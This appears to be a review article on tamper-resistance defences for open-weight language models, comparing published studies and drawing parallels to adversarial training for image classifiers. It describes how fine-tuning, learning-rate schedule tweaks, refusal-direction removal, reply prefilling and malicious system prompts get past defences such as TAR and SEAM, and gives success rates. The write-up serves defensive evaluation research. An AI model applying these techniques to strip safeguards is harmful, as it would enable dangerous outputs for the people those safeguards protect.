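Another change was to the schedule, which varies the learning rate during a run. One of the original attacks on TAR gave widely scattered results and sometimes failed. With a different schedule and everything else unchanged, it succeeded consistently with practically the same amount of computation. Tamirisa and colleagues had tested some schedules but not this one, and a reader could easily have assumed that their tests covered this kind of change.

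The prompt format affected scores even without tampering. In the standard version of the WMDP test, evaluators give the model a bare multiple-choice question and check which answer letter it assigns the highest probability. The first released TAR model scored about 25% this way. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the answer from its full reply, it scored above 45%. Much of the knowledge was still available to anyone who asked slightly differently, so the low starting score was misleading.

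Tamirisa and colleagues traced the rise to restricted biology text in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities. They removed that text and released a second model, whose score no longer rises with the chat format. The results with different seeds, trainers and schedules are for this second model. But Qi and colleagues found that it often produced nonsense in response to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 5% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74% before TAR. It also complied with 32% of the requests in a general test of harmful instructions, up from 22%. These results cast doubt on whether the protected model is worth using.

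### Recovering knowledge from unrelated data

RepNoise and TAR are both supposed to remove harmful information from the model. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the defended models on data that contained none of that information. If the information were gone, this fine-tuning could not restore it.

Further training restored much of what the defences had suppressed in both cases. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. The training passed over these examples many times, so it used about as much computation as the original attacks. For TAR, training on text from the set that the model was meant to remember restored most of its accuracy on restricted biology.

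This test is arguably unfair to RepNoise, whose stated aim was to withstand fine-tuning on harmful data. But it is a fair test of Rosati and colleagues' explanation for why RepNoise works, which is that it removes information and so makes it hard to recover. It is more accurate to say that both defences made the information harder to reach under some kinds of training. If the knowledge were gone, a developer would have reason to expect resistance to every fine-tuning attack that doesn't supply it again. Because it is only hidden, the developer has to test each kind of attack.

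### Why TAR sometimes held

Qi and colleagues looked at the attacks that TAR had withstood and found that the model's prediction error rose sharply in the first few steps. They suspect that TAR makes the earliest updates so large that they damage the model beyond recovery within the run. If so, an attacker only has to keep early training stable, which is why they chose the new schedule. With it, the spike largely disappeared and the error fell smoothly towards zero. This was an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

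Tamirisa and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because in the cases where TAR kept restricted knowledge low after an attack, the model's general accuracy was also low. They consider this acceptable because it is up to the attacker to keep the model useful. By the definition of tamper resistance in the first section, they are right that such an attack has failed. But an attacker whose training run ruins the model will start again from the original weights with a gentler method, so this failure gives little reason to expect the next attack to fail.

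They also defend TAR's design. An earlier method raised the attacker's error only in the first few simulated steps, and they chose their loss function to avoid this. During a test attack, the model's predictions stayed close to maximally uninformative for about 200 steps, which they take as evidence that the training objective works. Both accounts may be partly right, because the attacker's error can stay high along the paths that TAR's simulated attacks explored while the model is still easy to attack along a path that avoids the early spike. The revised tests include several schedules, but not the one that Qi and colleagues designed, so it's unclear whether even the 500-step claim would hold under that one.

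### Fifteen defences and a longer attack

The results for RepNoise and TAR might only reflect early methods and buggy tests. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) looks at newer defences and a more basic change to the attack, which is training for longer. It surveys fifteen methods, twelve of them published since 2025. Of the fifteen, twelve use "anchoring", which tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three use "self-destruction", which lets the model learn the behaviour but makes its general ability collapse in the process. These two approaches match the two ways an attack can fail in the formula for tamper resistance.

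They then reduced the fifteen training objectives to four templates. Each template adds a different kind of protection to ordinary safety training.

| Template | What the training tries to secure | Where the protection may end | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | The model stays safe after any small shift in its weights or activations | Beyond the size of shift allowed for in training | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
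| Information removal | Representations of harmful text carry nothing usable | Once further training has formed new representations | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | After a short simulated attack, the model is still safe or has become useless | Beyond the simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | Learning harmful answers damages general ability | Once further training has undone the link | SDD, SEAM |

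The robust-basin template minimises the worst value of L_align(θ + δ) over all shifts δ in a limited set Δ, where L_align combines safety and usefulness. The look-ahead template minimises L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ is the weights after a simulated attack and R penalises whatever the developer doesn't want to see at θ′. The first formula places no requirement on the model for shifts outside Δ, and the second places none after the last step of the simulated attack.

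Zloczower and colleagues argue from this that each defence contains a limited model of the attacker, and that nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public. With enough training, the model leaves the region the defence was built for. This argument makes erosion likely but doesn't prove it for any particular budget, because protection can extend beyond the conditions it was trained for. TAR's protection, for example, was trained against 64 simulated steps but extends to about 500 real ones.

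### What happened in 72 runs

To test the prediction, Zloczower and colleagues applied each of six of the fifteen defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Neither RepNoise nor TAR was among the six. They fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples, with three passes over the data, at each of three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. At 21 points in each run, they measured capability with 600 multiple-choice questions and harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores replies from 0 to 1 by how useful they are for the harmful request. They ran the same attack on the undefended models for comparison.

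Harmfulness was higher at the end of all 72 runs than at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference by the end.

The count of 72 gives equal weight to increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. It also leaves out the capability constraint, the limit c on how much capability an attack may remove. The attack clearly succeeded against Vaccine on Llama 2 at the highest learning rate, for example, where harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while capability improved from 0.451 to 0.537. CTRAP on Zephyr, an open model based on Mistral 7B, is a borderline case. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, but capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss of about 13%. This run would narrowly fail to count under a rule like the one Hossain and colleagues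 use, which allows a loss of 10% on their own exam. VAA on Qwen3 looks more like a damaged model than a successful attack, because capability fell by 44% and harmfulness peaked at 0.363 before dropping to 0.241.

VAA on Zephyr is the main exception. Its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069, whatever the learning rate. But the defense reduced the model's measured capability by more than a third before any attack, to 0.425 compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. After the attack at the highest learning rate, capability was 0.378.

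Each run used only one seed, which matters much more for VAA on Zephyr, where the attack failed, than for the runs in which it worked. One success shows that the attack can work, whatever happens with other seeds, but one failure is consistent with a success rate as high as 95%. Zloczower and colleagues point out that their three learning rates are different attacks, not repetitions, so the evidence that VAA resisted them on Zephyr is one run of each. They add that VAA might still fail under a longer attack than any they ran.

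Some features of the set-up may have made the defences look worse than they are. SAM-unlearning was designed to suppress biological knowledge, but here it had to prevent harmful replies in general. Other methods were designed for companies that offer fine-tuning as a service and can also control the later training, so only part of each could be used here. These are good reasons not to rank the six methods by their scores, but even allowing for them, the results don't support a claim that the methods, in the form tested here, protect open-weight models.

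### Is a pass at a small budget no evidence at all?

Zloczower and colleagues conclude that resistance at one training budget "is not evidence" of resistance at a larger one. This is sound practical advice, because the attacker chooses the budget after release, but taken literally, the claim is stronger than their data or argument can support.

R(b) is the hypothesis that the model resists every attack in the family that stays within budget b. A larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one does, because an attacker can stop early, or keep the version from partway through a run if that one is the most harmful. R(1,000 steps) therefore implies R(500 steps). A model that resists at 1,000 steps will pass a fair test at 500, while some models that fail at 1,000 will already fail at 500. The likelihood ratio for a pass at 500 steps is therefore above 1, so the pass is evidence for R(1,000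 steps).

A pass at one attack budget is weak evidence of resistance at a larger budget if most models that fail at the larger budget would pass at the smaller one. Suppose the probability of resistance at the larger budget was 0.10 before the test, and ignore measurement errors. If 90% of the models that fail at the larger budget pass at the smaller one, as might happen with budgets of 50,000 and 500 steps, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 and a pass raises the probability only to 0.11. If half of them pass, it rises to 0.18. If the budgets are close, such as 510 and 500 steps, perhaps only 5% of them pass, and the probability rises to 0.69.

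The 72 runs don't show where most defences fall on this scale. In most of them, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, after about as much training as it took with the undefended model. A test that stopped after the first pass would therefore have exposed many of the same weaknesses. These runs show that the defences offered little resistance to this attack, but they are less informative about defences that hold at a small budget and fail at a larger one, which is the case the conclusion describes. Measurements from early in each run can't reliably stand in for a small-budget attack, because the schedule was set for the full run and an attacker with a smaller budget would have used a different one.

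TAR is a cleaner example, although Zloczower and colleagues did not test it. In the corrected experiments of Tamirisa and colleagues, TAR resisted the attack for 500 steps with all five seeds but became unreliable before 1,000. The model, the data and the kind of attack stayed the same, and doubling the number of steps was enough to change the result.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that the plateau lasted longer each time they lengthened the simulated attacks, in stages from 8 steps to 64, so a developer can increase resistance by using more computing power. But producing a model that held for about 500 steps took 750 rounds of 64 simulated steps, or 48,000 in all. The developer has to do this training before release and for every attack that the defence is meant to cover, while an attacker only has to train for a little longer.

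## Why does resistance to one family often fail to carry over to another?

Suppose a developer with a very large budget kept lengthening TAR's simulated attacks and released a model that withstood every fine-tuning run an attacker could afford. Removing a refusal direction or prefilling a reply might still work against that model, even though both attacks are much more limited than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can in principle set the weights to any values, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) calls it the most expressive class of attack.

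It may not, because these defences don't limit which weights an attacker can end up with. They interfere with one way of getting there.

### Blocking the route

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the model's error on the attacker's examples (the gradient), then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A defence can make these steps useless or counterproductive for the attacker.

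SEAM, a defence from 2025, does this very directly. Write g_harm for the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers, and g_ord for the gradient of its error on ordinary text. One part of SEAM's training minimises

> L_SD = cos(g_harm, g_ord)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so training pushes them toward opposite directions. An attacker's step of size s changes the weights by −s · g_harm, which to a first approximation changes the error on ordinary text by −s · (g_harm · g_ord). If the gradients point in opposite directions, that change is positive, so each step that improves the model's harmful answers also makes it worse on ordinary text, and the attacker should end up with a broken model.

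But this only happens when an attacker follows g_harm. Removing a refusal direction requires no gradient, only the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and prefilling doesn't change the weights. There is therefore no reason to expect L_SD to protect against either attack. SEAM's training also includes a term that raises the error on harmful answers and one that rewards refusals, and these might help against attacks that don't follow g_harm.

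TAR has the same limitation for a different reason. Its training penalises harmful behaviour after simulated attacks, all of which are fine-tuning runs, so it doesn't penalise a model that would become dangerous after some other kind of edit.

H, the harmfulness of the attacked model, depends on the final weights, not on how the attacker reached them. A fine-tuning run could in principle end at the same weights as a direct edit. Making those weights hard to reach by gradient steps doesn't make them less harmful, and an attacker who can edit the model directly doesn't need gradient steps to reach them.

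### Leaving the knowledge in place

Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. Kuo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model on harmful examples therefore often just removes the refusals. If so, any other way of removing or bypassing the refusals will also work.

Direction removal adds no information to the model, so it can test this the same way Qi and colleagues' harmless training data did.

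Prefilling exploits a narrower weakness. Earlier research that Kuo and colleagues cite found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which are the tokens the attacker supplies.

A defence that protects only refusals leaves the knowledge in the model. Each attack family is another way to reach that knowledge, so protection against one may not help with the next. Keeping the knowledge out of the model should work against several families at once, although O'Brien and colleagues found attacks on internal activations surprisingly effective against their models trained on filtered data in one of two question formats.

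### Two defences against two simple attacks

Kuo and colleagues tested whether these weaknesses matter in practice. They applied TAR and SEAM to Llama 3.1, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, and to several smaller models. This version of TAR protects refusals by rewarding the model, after each simulated attack, for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. The simulated attacks lasted 4 to 16 steps, compared with up to 64 in the original, so the results apply to a lighter form of TAR than the one Tamirisa and colleagues released.

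They then attacked the defended models and an undefended reference by removing a refusal direction, prefilling the reply with a fixed, agreeable opening, or doing both. The requests came from three public collections, BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench. A separate language model judged whether each reply was harmful.

Direction removal raised the undefended 8-billion-parameter model's compliance with harmful BeaverTails requests from 13% to 85%. Compliance rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. SEAM therefore gave little protection against this attack, while TAR gave a good deal.

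Prefilling did much less, raising compliance from 2% to 6% with SEAM, from 5% to 9% with TAR, and from 13% to 20% without a defence. Both defended models still complied less often under this attack than the undefended model did with no attack, so the protection carried over here. However, the prefilled opening was a stock phrase, and Kuo and colleagues expect that an attacker who optimised it would do better.

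The results also vary by model. On a small Qwen model with SEAM, prefilling alone raised compliance from 1% to 34%, while the undefended model's compliance rate under the same attack was 27%. This is only one result, but it's a reason not to treat the low figures for Llama as typical.

A conference abstract, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, reports almost the same range of results for the same two attacks on the same three collections. It appears to be another version of this study, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. It concludes that current defences have not moved beyond "shallow alignment". The weak results for prefilling on the larger Llama model don't fit that description very well if "shallow" means that only the first few tokens are protected.

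### Ninety-six attempts at each question

The figures for direction removal come from a scoring rule that is generous to the attacker. The attacker can make the edit in any of the model's 32 layers and at any of three strengths, which gives 96 edited copies. Kuo and colleagues put each request to all 96 and counted a success if the judge marked even one reply as harmful. The 73% for SEAM is therefore the share of requests that at least one copy answered, and any single copy may have answered fewer.

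They also reported what happens with fewer copies, chosen either at random or by how well they did on a separate set of requests. These are the BeaverTails results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Copies the attacker may use | Compliance with SEAM | Compliance with TAR |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% | 5% |
| One, at random | 4% | 5% |
| One, chosen in advance | 58% | 6% |
| Ten, chosen in advance | 70% | 15% |
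| All 96 | 73% | 26% |

For SEAM, the scoring rule makes little practical difference. An attacker can find one effective edit and publish the edited model, which will comply with more than half of the requests for anyone who downloads it.

For TAR, the compliance rate depends heavily on whether the attacker uses one copy or many. The best single copy complied with 6% of requests, hardly more than the unedited model. To reach 26%, the attacker has to send every request to 96 copies and recognise the useful reply among them. Recognising it is easy enough for an insulting joke, but much harder for technical instructions that the attacker doesn't understand.

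The judge's mistakes also add up over 96 attempts. If it wrongly marked 0.3% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors were independent, it would report at least one success for about 25% of the requests (1 − 0.997⁹⁶). Errors on similar replies to the same request are surely not independent, so the real effect would be smaller. Still, a rise from 5% without a search to 26% with one is hard to interpret unless the unedited model also gets 96 attempts. Comparing TAR's 26% with the undefended model's 85% is more informative, because both went through the full search.

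### How much of TAR's protection survived?

How much protection TAR kept depends heavily on the model and the requests. The last column below gives the reduction in compliance relative to the undefended model after the same attack.

| Model and requests | Undefended | SEAM | TAR | Reduction with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, BeaverTails | 85% | 73% | 26% | 69% |
| Llama 8B, AdvBench | 97% | 96% | 62% or 68% | 36% or 30% |
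| Llama 8B, HarmBench | 97% | 93% | 33% or 77% | 66% or 21% |
| Gemma 1B, BeaverTails | 93% | 80% | 76% | 18% |

Two of the cells contain two figures because the paper reports both. Its main results give 33% for TAR on HarmBench after direction removal, but its results for smaller searches give 77% for what should be the same full search. The paper's current version doesn't explain the difference.

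The 77% looks more plausible. In the results for smaller searches, five randomly chosen copies already achieve 52% on average, and adding more copies can't lower the score, because a request counts as soon as any copy answers it. A full search that achieved only 33% would be impossible if both sets of results came from the same models and requests. If 77% is right, TAR lost most of its protection on HarmBench. If 33% is right, the attack barely worked, since this TAR model complied with 29% of the HarmBench requests before anybody attacked it. (The undefended model complied with only 7%, so on this collection TAR made the model less safe to begin with.)

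Kuo and colleagues also tested direction removal with a different judge and held-out BeaverTails requests, and it succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 99% against the undefended model. TAR reduced the attack's success in every comparison, but by between 16% and 69%, depending on the model, the requests and the judge. Citing only the 26% figure makes TAR's protection seem to transfer better than it does.

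It isn't clear why any of the resistance transferred. Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR's training suppresses harmful behaviour more strongly than SEAM's. They plotted the models' activations after the attack and found that harmful and harmless prompts were easiest to tell apart with TAR, then with SEAM, then with no defence. The models' resistance followed the same order, but two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six.

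Another possible explanation is that TAR made the model worse in general, so it gave fewer harmful answers that a judge would accept. On a test of ordinary instructions, which scores replies by their overlap with reference answers, TAR lowered the small Llama model's score from 29.0 to 22.9 and the larger model's from 31.6 to 28.9. SEAM left the small model at 28.9. TAR also held up best against direction removal on the small model, with 16% compliance compared with 68% for the undefended model. These results can't separate the two explanations, and both may be partly true.

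### Tampering that needs no training

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an "incomplete notion of tamper-resistance". Someone who runs a model on their own computer may have no reason to train it, because manipulating the prompt or the internal activations takes far fewer resources.

The paper tests three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model; SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, which had safety built into its pretraining; and a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard of the same type as SEAM. One attack combined a prefilled reply with malicious instructions in the system prompt (the text that tells a model how to behave throughout a conversation). The other removed refusals from the model's internal representations. The abstract reports "substantial increases in harmful response rates" but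 gives no figures.

Only the Llama model had a safeguard designed to resist fine-tuning, so it provides the most direct evidence of failed transfer. The results for the other two show that training-free attacks work on different kinds of models, but not whether they defeat a defence that has already passed a fine-tuning test. The paper counts malicious prompting as tampering, but it is an input attack under the definitions used here.

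The argument doesn't depend much on these details. If a claim covers every attack available to a person with the weights, fine-tuning is only one of them, and others often take less effort. The paper recommends testing prompts, representations and weights before release.

### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers ran into the same problem years earlier. A classifier labels pictures, and an attacker can often make it give the wrong label by changing the pixels slightly. The standard defence, adversarial training, is to train the model on many of these altered pictures with the correct labels.

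Attacks differ in what the attacker may change. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker can change every pixel, but only slightly. An L1 limit applies to the total change, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot. An L2 limit lies between these, and spatial attacks rotate or shift the picture. Results on these attacks show how training against one kind of change can fail to help against another, or even make the model more vulnerable to it. They don't measure how often tamper resistance transfers, because these attacks change the input, not the model.

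Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that some kinds of robustness are mutually exclusive in a simple artificial problem. A model has to guess a label, +1 or −1, from one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue equals the label with high probability. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly above zero when the label is +1 and slightly below zero when it is −1.

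With 10,000 weak clues and averages of ±0.02, for example, one weak clue is almost worthless. But their sum averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label about 98% of the time. Now compare two attackers:

- One may change every clue by up to 0.04 (an L∞ limit). This hardly affects the strong clue but can move the sum by 400, from +200 to −200.
- The other may make changes that add up to 2 (an L1 limit). This is enough to turn the strong clue from +1 into −1, but it can move the sum of the weak clues by at most 2.

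Relying on the strong clue protects a model from only the first attacker, and relying on the weak clues protects it from only the second. Tramèr and Boneh proved that any model, whatever combination of clues it uses, has an average error of at least 50% under the two attacks. A model could achieve 50% by always answering +1.

When an example has the label +1, the L∞ attacker can make the weak clues point to −1 and leave the strong clue pointing to +1. When the label is −1, the L1 attacker can flip the strong clue to +1 and leave the weak clues pointing to −1. The altered examples have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so they don't reveal the original label, and any answer the model gives will be right in one case and wrong in the other.

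Tramèr and Boneh point out that real data are far more complicated than this, and their experiments show a milder conflict. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a classifier trained against L∞ attacks got 71% of the pictures right under L∞ attacks, but only 16% when the attacker could choose either an L∞ or an L1 attack. A classifier trained against L1 attacks still got 53% right under L∞ attacks, while an undefended classifier got 0%. Resistance therefore transferred much better from L1 to L∞ than from L∞ to L1. A classifier trained against rotations and shifts got 0% right under L∞ attacks.

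Tramèr and Boneh also found a case in which gradient-based attacks made a classifier look more robust than it was. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the classifier trained against L∞ attacks learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are completely black, so a slight change to one of them had no effect on the output, and its gradient was zero. Gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks therefore got stuck, and the classifier appeared to resist them, but gradient-free attacks broke it. Even a classifier trained against all three kinds of attack had only 52% accuracy once they included gradient-free attacks in the test.

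### When more of the same training hurts

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, looked at what happens as developers strengthen the training against one kind of attack. They trained 48 classifiers on photographs of 100 kinds of object and tested them against eight attacks, including artificial fog, snow and warping. For each attack, they calculated

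> UAR = 100 × (sum of the classifier's accuracies) / (sum of the accuracies achieved by training against that attack)

where both sums cover six attack strengths. A score of 100 means that the classifier does as well as one trained specifically for the attack. The table shows results for classifiers trained only against L∞ attacks. The "unforeseen" score is an average over six attacks that were neither L∞ nor L2.

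| Strength of L∞ training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | L∞ score | L2 score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Some L∞ training helped against all the attacks. Beyond a strength of about 4, stronger training continued to improve the L∞ score for a while but lowered the others. A developer who looked only at the L∞ score would have chosen strength 16 and lost some protection against fog, snow and the other attacks. The classifiers also became less accurate on unaltered pictures, but this doesn't explain the whole decline in the other scores. Between strengths 4 and 32, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 16%, while the unforeseen score fell by 25% and the L2 score by 43%.

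Even at strength 32, the classifier was considerably more robust to unforeseen attacks than one with no adversarial training. In these experiments, then, robustness transferred in part, but optimising for one attack eventually reduced the transfer. The transfer also depended on which attack was used in training. Classifiers trained against L2 attacks scored up to 50.7 on unforeseen attacks, higher than any classifier trained against L∞ attacks.

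*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) later gave a formal definition of the problem. The developer trains against a set of possible changes S, and the attacker can use a larger set T that contains all of S. If L_S(f) and L_T(f) are the expected errors of a classifier f when the attacker picks the worst change from each set, then

> L_T(f) ≥ L_S(f)

because the attacker can always fall back on the changes in S. A test on S therefore gives a lower limit for the error the developer should expect, and no upper limit. In the notation for language models, the same is true when A grows from fine-tuning alone to fine-tuning plus direct edits.

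### Adding the missing attacks to the training

One response is to train against several kinds of attack at once. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's best classifier trained against both L∞ and L1 attacks got 61% right when the attacker could choose between them. Classifiers trained against only one kind got 71% and 66% right against that kind, so even if the two goals didn't conflict, a single classifier could have got at most 66%. Joint training helped a lot, but the result was about five percentage points below that limit.

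Researchers have since developed better ways to train a model against several kinds of attack at once. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) reviews several, including MSD, which combines different kinds of change in one training procedure, and E-AT, which uses fine-tuning to reduce the computation. But *RAMP* (2024), which proposes another method, still reports that classifiers trained against L∞ attacks are not robust to L1 and L2 attacks, and that all the defences reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures.

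Training a model against several attacks can also leave it vulnerable to combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier on MNIST that got 84% right when the attacker could choose between L∞ changes and rotations. When the attacker combined a smaller amount of each, accuracy fell to 63%. Language models can have the same weakness. In Kuo and colleagues' tests of SEAM on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, compliance was 20% with prefilling alone, 41% with direction removal alone and 80% with both.

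Kuo and colleagues added direction removal to the training of language models in a method called ART. At each step, ART removes a refusal direction from a copy of the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the edited copy would be worse at producing harmful answers. On a small Gemma model, this lowered compliance with harmful requests after direction removal from 93% to 49% with no other defence, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. It also reduced compliance under prefilling to almost nothing, although ART had not trained on prefilled replies.

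ART's resistance to direction removal did not carry over to fine-tuning on the larger Llama model, where fine-tuning worked as well as before. Kuo and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that ART reduces the success of both attacks. A developer who wants protection against both would have to train against both, and Tramèr and Boneh found that the computation needed for such training grows in proportion to the number of attack types. TAR's training already takes a lot of computation with fine-tuning alone.

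## When does resistance to one family predict resistance to another?

ART's unplanned protection against prefilling shows that resistance to one family of attacks sometimes carries over to another. Developers could do much less testing if they could predict when this will happen. They might expect resistance to carry over because results for the two families have been correlated on earlier models, because one family contains the other, or because the model has a property that defeats both.

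### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues measured how the results of different attacks are related. They applied eight unlearning methods, including RepNoise, TAR, ELM and Representation Rerouting (RR), to the same Llama 3 chat model. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each method and added the public TAR release, for a total of 65 models.

Four of the five input attacks were automated searches for adversarial text, including one in which a language model wrote and revised the text. The fifth was a prompt written by hand. Of the six tampering attacks, one changed the embeddings (the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens), one changed later activations, one pruned the weights, and three fine-tuned the model. The three fine-tuning attacks were low-rank fine-tuning on harmless text, low-rank fine-tuning on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology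 papers.

For each model and attack, Che and colleagues recorded how far the attack raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. This gave them a table with 65 rows and 11 columns. They weighted each model by an unlearning score,

> score = [(W(M) − W(M′)) − (U(M) − U(M′))] / (W(M) − 0.25)

where M is the original model, M′ is the unlearned one, W is accuracy on WMDP, U is general usefulness, and 0.25 is the accuracy of guessing. A model scores 1 if its WMDP accuracy drops to the level of guessing and it loses no usefulness. The best RR model scored 0.96. The best TAR model scored only 0.09, because it could barely write fluent text.

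They then used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying patterns that reproduce most of the variation in their results. Three patterns reproduced 89% of it, so a model's resistance to a few well-chosen attacks could largely predict its resistance to the others.

Part of this result comes from the choice of attacks. The input attacks correlate with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so five of the eleven columns are nearly duplicates. The largest pattern separates the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from the other nine attacks, and the patterns together don't form a single scale from weak models to strong ones. Pruning, harmless fine-tuning and the changes to embeddings and activations tracked the input attacks much better than fine-tuning on biology papers did. Fine-tuning on harmful material, the test developers most often report, therefore seems to have had the least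 in common with the other attacks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute supplied a further input attack and kept it secret from the team members who built the defences. The results of this attack correlated less well with those of the tampering attacks, but they still correlated with the results of pruning and harmless fine-tuning.

### On which side does the estimate err?

Fine-tuning may still give an upper limit on how well input attacks can do. The better of a low-rank and a full fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the Institute's secret attack on 60. These results support the statement in Che and colleagues' abstract that tampering gives conservative estimates of the success of input attacks. Fine-tuning overstates how well input attacks will do, so it understates the model's robustness. In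 their introduction, however, they reverse the direction and write that fine-tuning can "conservatively over-estimate a model's robustness".

If fine-tuning fails against a model, input attacks should fail too. But few of the 65 models test this inference, because fine-tuning worked against nearly all the methods. For the best RR model, tampering raised accuracy to 66%, while the best input attack raised it to 28%. The 66% figure is a conservative upper limit for input attacks, but a developer can't use it to judge whether prompts are a danger.

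The informative models are those that resist fine-tuning, and TAR was the only method that did. Only one of nine fine-tuning configurations raised the TAR model's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and the best input attack raised it only from 28% to 29%. This fits the inference that resistance to fine-tuning predicts resistance to input attacks. But the TAR model struggles to write fluently, so both kinds of attack may have failed because it had little capability left to recover.

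The 65 models also come from only eight methods applied to one original model, so they are not independent cases. Even if the limit had held for all eight methods, counting each method as one case would give a 95% upper bound of 31% on the limit's failure rate for a new method, assuming new methods resemble the old ones.

Che and colleagues tested predictions on methods that had not been used to fit them, which is close to a developer's real situation. They predicted the success of the best input attack from the results of other attacks. With four attacks to predict from, the best prediction scored 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks, where 1 is perfect. However, only five sets of four consist entirely of input attacks, while 330 sets are possible if any attack is allowed. The 330 include those five, so their best score can't be lower,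 and some of the gain may come from having more sets to choose from.

The pattern was weaker for refusals. On nine models, most of them with extra refusal training, fine-tuning beat the best of the five input attacks eight times, but the success of tampering did not clearly correlate with that of input attacks. Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation, correlated well with tampering but often did better, so tampering success was not an upper limit on Cascade's success. Results also carried over poorly to a different set of biology questions from the Institute, even though the subject was similar.

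### A defence built to beat the predictor

A correlation across existing defences may not hold for a new one. Suppose that the success of attack families F and G on a model has a shared part, q, and a separate part for each family:

> x_F = q + e_F  and  x_G = q + e_G

If the variance of q is four times that of either separate part, the correlation between x_F and x_G is 0.8. On a model where F does 30 percentage points worse than average, G should then do about 24 points worse than average.

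That prediction assumes that the new model was made the same way as the old ones. A developer who trains against F can gain all 30 points by lowering e_F alone, which leaves G as effective as before. Nothing in the training favors changing q, and e_F may well be easier to change. SEAM, which direction removal largely defeated, is a likely example.

Of the eight methods that Che and colleagues used, only RepNoise and TAR were designed to resist fine-tuning. The study's correlations therefore come mostly from defences that nobody had optimised against fine-tuning attacks, which served as the predictor. The correlations are a better guide to other defences like these than to defences tuned on fine-tuning attacks, which are the subject of most claims of tamper resistance.

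### When one family contains another

Inclusion doesn't depend on past models at all. Suppose that for every attack g in family G there is an attack f in family F, also within the budget, that produces the same model:

> f(M) = g(M)

If M resists every attack in F, it must also resist every attack in G, because any g that broke it would have a matching f that broke it too. This holds for any defence design. But evaluators test only a few attacks in F, so their results don't show that M resists all of them.

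Low-rank fine-tuning shows what goes wrong. Its add-on to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, U and V:

> W′ = W + UV

Full fine-tuning could in principle reach any W′ of this form, so low-rank fine-tuning is mathematically a special case of it. Yet a model that resists several full fine-tuning attacks may still be vulnerable to low-rank ones. The two attacks that beat TAR in its original tests were both low-rank. Che and colleagues also found that low-rank and full fine-tuning were less alike than input attacks and changes to activations, even though the latter two belong to different families.

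They differ because they take different steps. If D is the gradient of the attacker's error with respect to W and s is the step size, full fine-tuning changes W by −sD. One step on U and V changes it, to a first approximation, by

> −s(D·VᵀV + UUᵀ·D)

A low-rank step usually points in a different direction from a full fine-tuning step, so the two attacks soon reach different weights. A defence that disrupts full fine-tuning steps may leave low-rank steps usable. Although full fine-tuning could have reached the same W′ as the low-rank attack, testing it doesn't show resistance to the low-rank attack if none of the tested runs reached W′.

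Resistance to one family covers an attack from another only if the first family can reproduce that attack within the claim's budget. Removing a refusal direction changes each edited matrix by a matrix of rank one, so low-rank fine-tuning could represent the result exactly. But the edit takes no training steps, while fine-tuning might need thousands to reach the same weights, if it reached them at all. A claim of resistance to 500 steps of fine-tuning therefore doesn't cover the edit.

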